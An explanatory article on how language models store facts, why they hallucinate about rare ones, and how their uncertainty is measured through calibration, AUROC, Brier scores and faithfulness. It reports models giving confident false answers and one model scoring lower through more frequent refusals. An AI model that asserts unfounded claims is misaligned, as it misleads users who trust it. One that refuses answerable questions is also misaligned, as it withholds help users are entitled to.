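# How AI systems should represent and report uncertainty about parts of their own knowledge

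## What it means for a model to be uncertain about part of its knowledge

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run chat assistants on these models, and people ask the assistants factual questions on nearly every subject. The assistants nearly always answer, but their answers are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Researchers who study uncertainty in language models look for ways to identify which answers are probably right and to tell the reader.

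A model will typically answer both "When was Barack Obama born?" and "When was Mark Bils born?" with a date and nothing else. Thousands of web pages give Obama's birth date, August 4, 1961, but very few give that of Bils, an American economist. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses "March 22, 1958" as its example of a reply to the question about Bils, and that reply reads as firmly as the one about Obama.

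A firm answer can be weak evidence that a model knows something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Confident false statements like these are called hallucinations.

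A better system would state Obama's birthday without qualification and handle the economist's differently. It could hedge, which means making a claim with words that lower its certainty, such as "I think he was born in 1958, but I'm not sure." It could abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know. Or it could run a search. OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave list expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from errors. But when Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, put factual questions to five Gemini and GPT models in a plain format, the models never hedged, even on questions where a model's repeated answers contradicted one another.

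### How a model comes to hold a fact

Training starts with a network whose parameters, its adjustable numbers, are random. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Engineers feed the network an enormous amount of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, first with written examples of instructions and good responses, later with rewards for outputs that people or automatic graders rate highly.

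Saying that a model holds Obama's birthday in its parameters means only that training, rather than someone entering the date into a table, has set those numbers so that the model gives the right date when asked, without a search tool. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. A fact that appears rarely in the training data is a long-tail fact. The knowledge boundary separates facts a model can state reliably from facts it cannot. The boundary is not sharp, since for many facts the model answers correctly on some attempts and not on others.

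### Why next-word probability is not the chance of being true

A model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. For an answer made of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$ to a question $q$, that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

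Wagner and Abend give several reasons not to read this number as the chance that the answer is correct, using a coin that favours heads as the example for most of them.

The simplest reason that the probability of a model's words can differ from its probability for an event is that the same event can be worded in several ways. "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" report the same event, and each takes a share of the probability, so neither share is the probability of heads. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers the proposal that a model's degree of belief in "Fincher directed Fight Club" is the probability of the token "Yes" after the matching question, and finds it implausible because other tokens also express agreement. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing works for a yes-or-no question, but it is hard to say how much of the probability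 of "probably heads" should count towards heads.

What people write also differs from what is true. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Some people write that the Earth is flat, and a model that reproduced their share of the text would give the claim too high a probability. Even training text without errors would not prevent false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that has learned to predict text well from a limited sample should still be expected to state some falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could determine from that sample.

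The most fundamental reason is that post-training can reward accuracy. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model must predict the next toss. The model will be right most often if it always answers "heads", so its ideal probability of producing "heads" is 1, even though the chance of heads is 0.6. Similarly, if 1958 is the best available guess for Mark Bils, a model trained for accuracy should produce 1958 on every attempt, however weak the guess.

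Next-word probability is still useful as a starting point for an estimate, but someone has to check that estimate against right and wrong answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), models that have not gone through post-training have fairly trustworthy probabilities on multiple-choice tests, where an answer is a single letter and the problem of wording mostly disappears.

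### Calibration and discrimination

Checking a model's uncertainty requires a verdict on whether each answer was right and a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the estimated chance that the answer is right. The score can come from token probabilities, a percentage the model writes out, or some other signal.

Reliability can only be measured over a set of questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A region of knowledge is such a set, in which the questions share a subject, language, period, kind of fact or degree of obscurity. Questions about economists' birth dates are one example.

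Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Among answers given at 70%, 70% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

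A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration, but the result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that anyone can push the error towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates that loophole with a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. All the answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated. Yet its confidence doesn't help a reader pick out the 40 wrong answers.

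A model that gives every answer the same confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half a win. Every draw from the constant model is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

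A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared distance between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Here are three invented models, each right on 60 of 100 questions.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.6 on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
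| Confidence 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right) and 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Confidence 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

ECE cannot distinguish the first two models, but the Brier score can because it also measures how usefully the confidence scores are spread. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into a calibration part, a part called resolution that rewards this spread, and a part that depends only on how many answers were right. For the first model, the last part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and there is no resolution to reduce it. The second model's resolution lowers its score by 0.09. The Brier score can still mislead because it also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 0.95 on everything scores about 0.05, far better than the second model in the table, even though its confidence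 does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because the third model can have a perfect AUROC even though its scores are meaningless as probabilities. Yona and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, advise researchers who want to eliminate hallucinations to put discrimination first. They have the better case when the goal is to find what a model does not know, because bad calibration can often be fixed. Given enough graded answers, an engineer can replace each score with the accuracy observed at that score, which would turn the third model's 0.99 into 1 and its 0.98 into 0. This correction can't separate the constant model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score. In a simulation with 25,000 synthetic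 answers, Yona and colleagues applied a similar correction and got nearly perfect calibration, but an AUROC of only 0.71.

A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in each region. Suppose a model reports 0.8 confidence on every birthday and is asked about equal numbers of presidents and economists. If it is right on all the presidents and 60% of the economists, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Even the overall figure is currently hard to find. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

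### Missing knowledge, unclear questions and things nobody knows

Uncertainty differs from missing knowledge, though the two often occur together. A model that learned a false date from many pages will repeat it every time, showing no uncertainty even though it lacks the fact. Another model may give the right date on most attempts and a wrong one on the rest, so it in some sense knows the date but is still uncertain about it.

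Uncertainty can also come from an ambiguous question. "When was George Bush born?" has two good answers, one for each president of that name, and more training would not reduce them to one. The useful response is to ask which Bush the user means or to give both dates. For William Shakespeare's exact date of birth, a system should answer that nobody knows, because his baptism record survives but no birth record does. A search is the obvious next step only in a case like Mark Bils's birthday, which is on record somewhere.

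The technical terms are used inconsistently. Most writers call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove aleatoric. Yona and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, swap the two terms. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both, using "data uncertainty" when a question has no unique objective answer and "model uncertainty" when it has one that is beyond the model. A drawback of this division is that it puts the Bush and Shakespeare cases in the same category, though they call for very different replies. But it captures the important difference that missing knowledge is always relative to a particular model, while a question's ambiguity does not depend on who is answering.

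A model's skill at rejecting faulty questions is poor evidence that it can recognise its own ignorance. Ren and colleagues tested 18 models on more than 3,500 questions, asking each model to answer, to label the question as faulty, or to label it as beyond its own ability. They scored the use of each label from 0 to 100, giving high scores only to models that caught most of the right cases and raised few false alarms. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 at spotting faulty questions and 29 at recognising its own gaps. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored about 70 and 4. Step-by-step reasoning often made models worse at recognising their gaps. The largest Qwen3 model's score for this fell from 53 to 41 on knowledge questions in its reasoning version, and from 85 to 0 on mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues suspect that reasoning training leads models to expect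 every question to have a solution, and so to attribute failure to the question.

### Matching the world and matching the model's own state

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A separate standard is whether its answers express the confidence it actually has. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses the word "calibrated" for both standards, although they can conflict. It says Claude should have uncertainty that fits the evidence and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

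The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues made the second demand measurable. Ask a model the same question $k$ more times (they used 20) and let $c$ be the number of new answers that contradict the original one. The model's intrinsic confidence in the original answer is then:

$$\text{intrinsic confidence} = 1 - \frac{c}{k}$$

A model's intrinsic uncertainty about a claim is the share of its repeated answers that contradict the claim. Answers that differ only in level of detail, such as "Honolulu" and "Hawaii", do not contradict each other. If 8 of 20 repeated answers contradict a date, the model's intrinsic confidence in that date is 0.6. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. The model expresses its uncertainty faithfully when decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence. Stating the date flatly has a decisiveness of 1, which is 0.4 too high, while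 a hedge that readers take to mean "60% likely" is exactly faithful.

Yona and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how calibration and faithfulness can conflict. In it, a model has absorbed a conspiracy theory from its training text and repeats it without variation. Calibration requires a heavy hedge because the claim is false, while faithfulness requires a plain assertion because the model has no internal uncertainty about it. That assertion would still be a harmful hallucination, so faithfulness cannot be the only goal. However, Yona and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that faithfulness is achievable, whereas cleanly separating true from false is not.

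Wagner and Abend think the measurement rests on a mistake. A model that aims at accuracy should repeat its best guess, so consistent answers may reflect how it picks answers and reveal little about how likely they are to be right. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 show that answers about obscure facts do vary, and that variation is a real warning. The objection does apply to agreement, which is much weaker evidence of knowledge than disagreement is of ignorance. That evidence gets weaker the more post-training concentrates a model on a single answer. Wagner and Abend would rather the model write a probability in its reply, though they concede that these probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

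## How language models store facts, and why rare facts are stored poorly

A language model turns the words "Barack Obama was born in" into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by its parameters and adds the result back to the vectors. If training has gone well, some of those multiplications respond to the name and make the model more likely to output "1961". *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites research that treats certain layers as a memory in which a pattern in the input acts as a key and the layer's response to it carries the fact.

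All facts share the same parameters, and there are far more facts than separate places to put them. A vector of $N$ numbers has only $N$ directions at right angles to one another, so a model that stores more than $N$ facts has to let them overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, use it to explain why rare facts get lost. Two random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1/100 when $N$ is 10,000. One such overlap is harmless, but recalling a fact picks up a little of a great many others, and that interference acts as noise. In this picture the model recalls the fact only if its signal is stronger than the noise:

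$$s(f) > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $f$ is how often the fact appeared in training, and $s(f)$ is the strength of its trace, which grows with $f$. More text about a fact raises the left side, and a larger model lowers the right. This account is simplified, and the data of Smith and colleagues fit it but don't rule out other accounts.

### How many facts fit

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit settles one yes-or-no question, so picking out one birthday from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16.

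In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented people so that they would know exactly how much information there was to learn. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, about 47.6 bits of information excluding the name. They trained small models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, only on short biographies containing these details. From the probability each model gave to the correct details, they calculated at least how many bits it had stored. When every fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

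At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes), enough for the details of about 336 million of these invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so in theory a fairly small model could store all of it.

Real models fall well short of this, and the same experiments suggest why. Most web text contains little worth storing, but it still takes up parameters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models trained on each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as they had without the junk. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 0.4 billion bits instead of 16 billion. Repeating each fact 1,000 times instead reversed most of the loss. Marking the useful text with a special token, much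 as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

Varied wording also matters, though mostly for retrieving facts. Models trained 1,000 times on one fixed biography per person stored nearly as many bits as models trained on biographies reworded each time. However, Allen-Zhu and Li had found earlier that models trained on such repetitive text can recite it but almost never use it to answer questions. A fact from one much-copied web page may therefore be harder for a model to use in an answer than the number of copies suggests.

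Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so the models could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They measured memorisation by how much further a string could be compressed with the model than without it. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, but one model of that size was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. When trained on ordinary text, their models memorised specific details until they were full and then shifted towards general patterns.

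The number of bits stored per parameter depends heavily on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar random-data design and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The 2-bit figure is the most relevant to factual questions, because Allen-Zhu and Li checked that their models could use what they had stored. That figure is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction for any real model.

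### Frequency and popularity

Real models tend to be more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of trivia questions, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

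People who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, so questions about rare things don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training set, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had plenty of documents, so frequency seems to affect accuracy, not just correlate with it. The document counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents checked contained enough information to answer the question.

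Training sets are often secret, so later work tends to use an entity's popularity as a stand-in for its frequency in the data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions generated from the public database Wikidata, each with a popularity score. It found that models could answer from memory for popular subjects but needed retrieved text for the rest.

Popularity still matters for much newer models. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the accuracy of long answers, and GPT-5 got 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known entities, depending on the domain, and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured separately how much a model produces about an entity and how much of that is correct. GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts for the most popular group and 24% for the least popular, while the share of its statements that were correct fell only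 from 79% to 76%. So a model can say less when it knows less, though Llama 4 Scout produced under a tenth of the reference facts at every level of popularity.

### What a larger model adds

Li put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest include naming a little-cited computer scientist's subfield and one paper, colleague or institution. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones scored about the same as older ones of the same size, even though small models improved quickly at reasoning over that period. Li's explanation is that a better method can compress a skill, but a model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened from other facts, so it has to store the date.

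Some of the link between size and score comes from how Li built the test. Li used six models of increasing size to set the tiers, and threw out questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This filtering shouldn't affect the comparison between old and new models of equal size, which is the more surprising result.

The strongest models Li tested answered many questions about rare facts correctly. GPT-5.5 got 83% overall and 67% in the second-hardest tier. In the hardest tier, leading models got 22–28%, and Li attributes part of that to lucky guesses. "I don't know" counts as a miss, so the scores understate what cautious models know. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, below Opus 4.6 at 74%, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals.

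Smith and colleagues measured size and rarity together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked all the references automatically, using a service that one of the authors co-founded. For 16 of the models they fitted this formula, where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

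$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Model size and the amount of literature on a topic together explain about 60% of the variation in quality. Their coefficients, 1.48 for size and 0.46 for literature, imply that a topic with a tenth as much literature needs a model about twice as large for the same quality. The amount of literature differs between topics by many factors of ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are guesses, since the largest model in the fit had 405 billion parameters, but they are well below the quadrillion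 that Kandpal and colleagues projected in 2022 for rare trivia.

The kind of error also changes with model size. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Mid-sized models often name a real paper but get the journal, year or co-author wrong. These errors are harder for a reader to catch because most of the reference is correct.

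### Stored but not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters encoded facts that their answers didn't show. They asked about 1,700 questions about facts such as spouses and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They ranked the answers using the model's outputs, such as the probability of each answer, and separately using a probe, a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activations. They scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe scored 40% higher on average than the best output-based method, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

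For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer the probe ranked first. This example doesn't prove that the model had stored anything about the bus, because "Volvo" is in the question and a probe could favour that answer for that reason alone. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than coming up with it.

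*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it, even when the model's internals are secret. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. If the model usually supplied the fact, they counted it as stored. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club).

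GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly 26–34% of them. Popularity made much more difference to recall than to storage, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
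| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when it reversed that order. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the model has stored the connection but can't always recall it when the question is reversed.

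Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the bottleneck, and they make a good case for facts on Wikipedia. But even the least-viewed fifth of their pages come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. Li's questions cover rarer facts. Reasoning helped most in the middle tiers and did nothing in the hardest one, as one would expect if there was nothing to recall. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also suggests that small models lack some rare facts. It looked at questions on obscure entities that Mistral-7B had answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence. In about a third of them, the first token of the right answer was not among the model's 100 most probable. As the Volvo case showed, a low probability can't prove a fact is absent, but absence is the simpler explanation when the fact is very rare and the model is small.

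### How reasoning brings facts back

Reasoning helps language models answer even a question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", which leaves nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Thinking to Recall*, using three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question in two test sets and counted how many questions a model got right at least once. Reasoning raised this count for every model on both test sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. If the models had only needed more tries, they would have caught up over 100 attempts without reasoning.

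Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The rest comes from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers gave it that list with the line containing the answer removed.

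But the model can invent the related facts too. On the harder test set, 41% of answers were right when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. So a longer chain of reasoning about an obscure subject isn't in itself a reason to trust the answer more. Ren and colleagues also found that reasoning often made models worse at recognising what they don't know.

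Training can probably improve recall further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can, and that further training with rewards for correct answers improves their recall.

### Knowledge near the cutoff date

Recent events are a special case of rare facts. Developers usually publish a cutoff date, when they stopped collecting training text. By that date, people have had years to write about an event from three years earlier but only weeks to write about one from the previous month, so models store less about events shortly before the cutoff.

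Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that the gap can be years. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023, and defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but they predicted the 2019 versions best. The researchers searched the training data and found that newer web crawls contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Software meant to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so the old versions pile up and outweigh the new one.

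Effective cutoffs also differ by source. For New York Times articles, which rarely change after publication, the effective cutoffs of the models Cheng and colleagues could test matched the stated ones. A single date for the whole model can be about right for news but badly wrong for anything that gets revised, such as tax rules. Some models have a sharp cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found that Grok-4 answered well up to late 2024, after which its accuracy dropped and its refusals rose together.

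A model that has learned an updated fact may still answer with the old one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the country's local map, using only changes the models had been shown to know. With no date in the prompt, 12 of them gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time. The other four, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so between 6% and 70% of the time, and less often when the prompt gave a date after the reform. Most of these models would therefore appear not to know about the reform unless the question mentioned it, and a user who types in an old address may not mention it.

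## Whether a vague picture of everything supports reliable claims about remote facts

A language model that has lost the details of an obscure subject often keeps something, such as a rough period, a country or a profession. That suggests an argument for trusting its answers on subjects it learned poorly:

1. The system has some representation of every subject.
2. That representation carries information about the subject.
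3. So the system's claims about remote subjects deserve some trust.

The conclusion also needs the premise that the claims are no more detailed than the information behind them. If a model has only enough information to place someone's birth in the late 1950s, that information is a reason to trust "the late 1950s" but not "March 22, 1958".

In *Monadology*, an essay he began in 1714, the philosopher Leibniz held a very strong version of both premises. He thought the world consists of simple, mind-like units called monads, each of which represents the whole universe. Matter fills all of space, so every movement affects every body, however distant, and an observer who saw everything could read in any one body what is happening everywhere. But a monad represents distinctly only the things nearest to it or greatest in relation to it, and represents the rest confusedly. A soul therefore holds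 information about remote things that it can't retrieve, because, he wrote, it "can read in itself only what is represented there distinctly".

A language model is worse off than a monad, because text does not fill the world as Leibniz thought matter did. A birthday that nobody wrote down leaves no trace in the text a model learns from. Leibniz compared a mass of confused perceptions to the dizziness that comes from spinning round. A dizzy person notices the dizziness, but a language model writes equally clear sentences whether its information is good or bad.

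Chiang (2023) made the same point in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* with the example of a photocopier. In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. The copier saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image only once, and its software had treated the three labels as the same patch. A smudged label would have warned readers of the error, but the wrong labels were easy to read. Chiang thinks of a language model as a similarly compressed copy of the web, and of hallucinations as compression errors that are hard to notice because the blur "doesn't make the picture as a whole look less sharp".

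### What a model has on an obscure subject

A model has some representation of every subject only because it turns any text into vectors, and it does this as readily for invented people as for real ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same on invented concepts as on rare real ones. So the fact that a model has a representation of a subject, and can write fluently from it, is no evidence that the representation contains any information about that subject.

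Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, measured how much information about places and dates the activations of Llama-2 models contain. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the models and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They fitted a probe that predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those activations, and tested it on places not used to fit it. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City, and also fitted probes to predict dates, such as the year a historical figure died.

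Their main score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A probe that always guessed the average location would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The square root of 1 − R² gives the typical error as a share of the spread of the places, which is easier to picture. Gurnee and Tegmark avoid stating errors in kilometres, since missing by 500 km matters much more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. Their alternative is proximity error, the share of places that the probe put closer to the true spot than it put the place in question. Chance is 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

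| Names | R² | Typical error as a share of the spread | Proximity error | Proximity error with the whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 30% | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 37% | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 80% | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 41% | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | 34% | 0.105 | 0.122 |

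The last column shows a harder test, in which the probe was trained without any examples from the same country, state, borough, century or decade as the test item. Its predictions got worse for places, especially in New York, but hardly any worse for dates. It tended to put places in a country left out of training in the right direction from other places, but not in the right spot.

The New York row comes closest to a test of remote facts, because most of those places are obscure schools, churches and bridges. For the world map, Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, so the 0.911 score applies to fairly well-known places. Every example the New York probe learned from is in the city, so its score measures only how well the activations locate a place within the city, which is not very well. Larger models do better, though. The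 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.219 on the same places.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, but in this case the model seems to use at least some of it. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of a single date-sensitive neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model, they changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

So the representation carries information, at least about place and time, though it is coarser for obscure things. Whether coarse information is useful depends on the fact in question.

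### Facts that can be inferred and facts that cannot

A model with vague knowledge can still get a rough date right without having stored it, because other facts narrow the range. Someone who finished a doctorate in 1985, for example, was probably born in the 1950s or early 1960s. Similarly, a surname suggests a country, and a journal article's title usually indicates its field. A wrong date can also be close enough to be useful, such as a guess of 1957 for someone born in 1958.

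Nothing else about a person helps a model guess their birthday. If it hasn't retained the date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly, however much it has learned about birthdays in general. A court's case number is worse, because a number with one wrong digit may belong to a different case.

Kalai and Vempala call a fact systematic when a learner could use a rule to work it out from the rest of the training text, as with 572 < 120,523, and arbitrary when no such rule exists. Chiang uses arithmetic to draw the same contrast. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out and store the rules of arithmetic, which reproduce every sum exactly and also give sums that were never in the file.

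Most questions fall in between, because an AI system can infer the general part of the answer but the details are arbitrary. For a birth date, it can infer roughly the decade, but the month and day are arbitrary.

But a correct inference isn't always knowledge of the subject. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that a model asked where someone was born could answer "Russia" just because the name sounds Russian. That guess will often be right, and a reader who wants only a likely answer can use it. But it is based on where people with similar names were born, so it will be wrong about a person with a Russian name who was born in Buenos Aires, and nothing in the answer will show the error.

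### Why a base model must make errors about arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often a base model, trained to predict text but not yet post-trained, makes false statements about arbitrary facts. The limit depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text.

The reasoning starts with a result I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collector writes down facts as they turn up, and 20% of the entries so far are facts that have turned up only once. Then the chance that the next entry will be new to the collector is also about 20%.

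About 20% of the facts in this stream were not in the training text, so if a model imitates the stream well, about 20% of its statements must also be ones that were not in that text. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

For $n$ training documents, the limit holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times |\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

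$\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents, $n$. Suppose a million documents each state one fact about who ate what for lunch, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once, so $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.2. Suppose also that there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, and that miscalibration is 0.02. The lower limit on the share of the model's statements about lunches that are false is then 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%, even though every document it learned from was true.

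The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one fact, and all the documents are true.
- The documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
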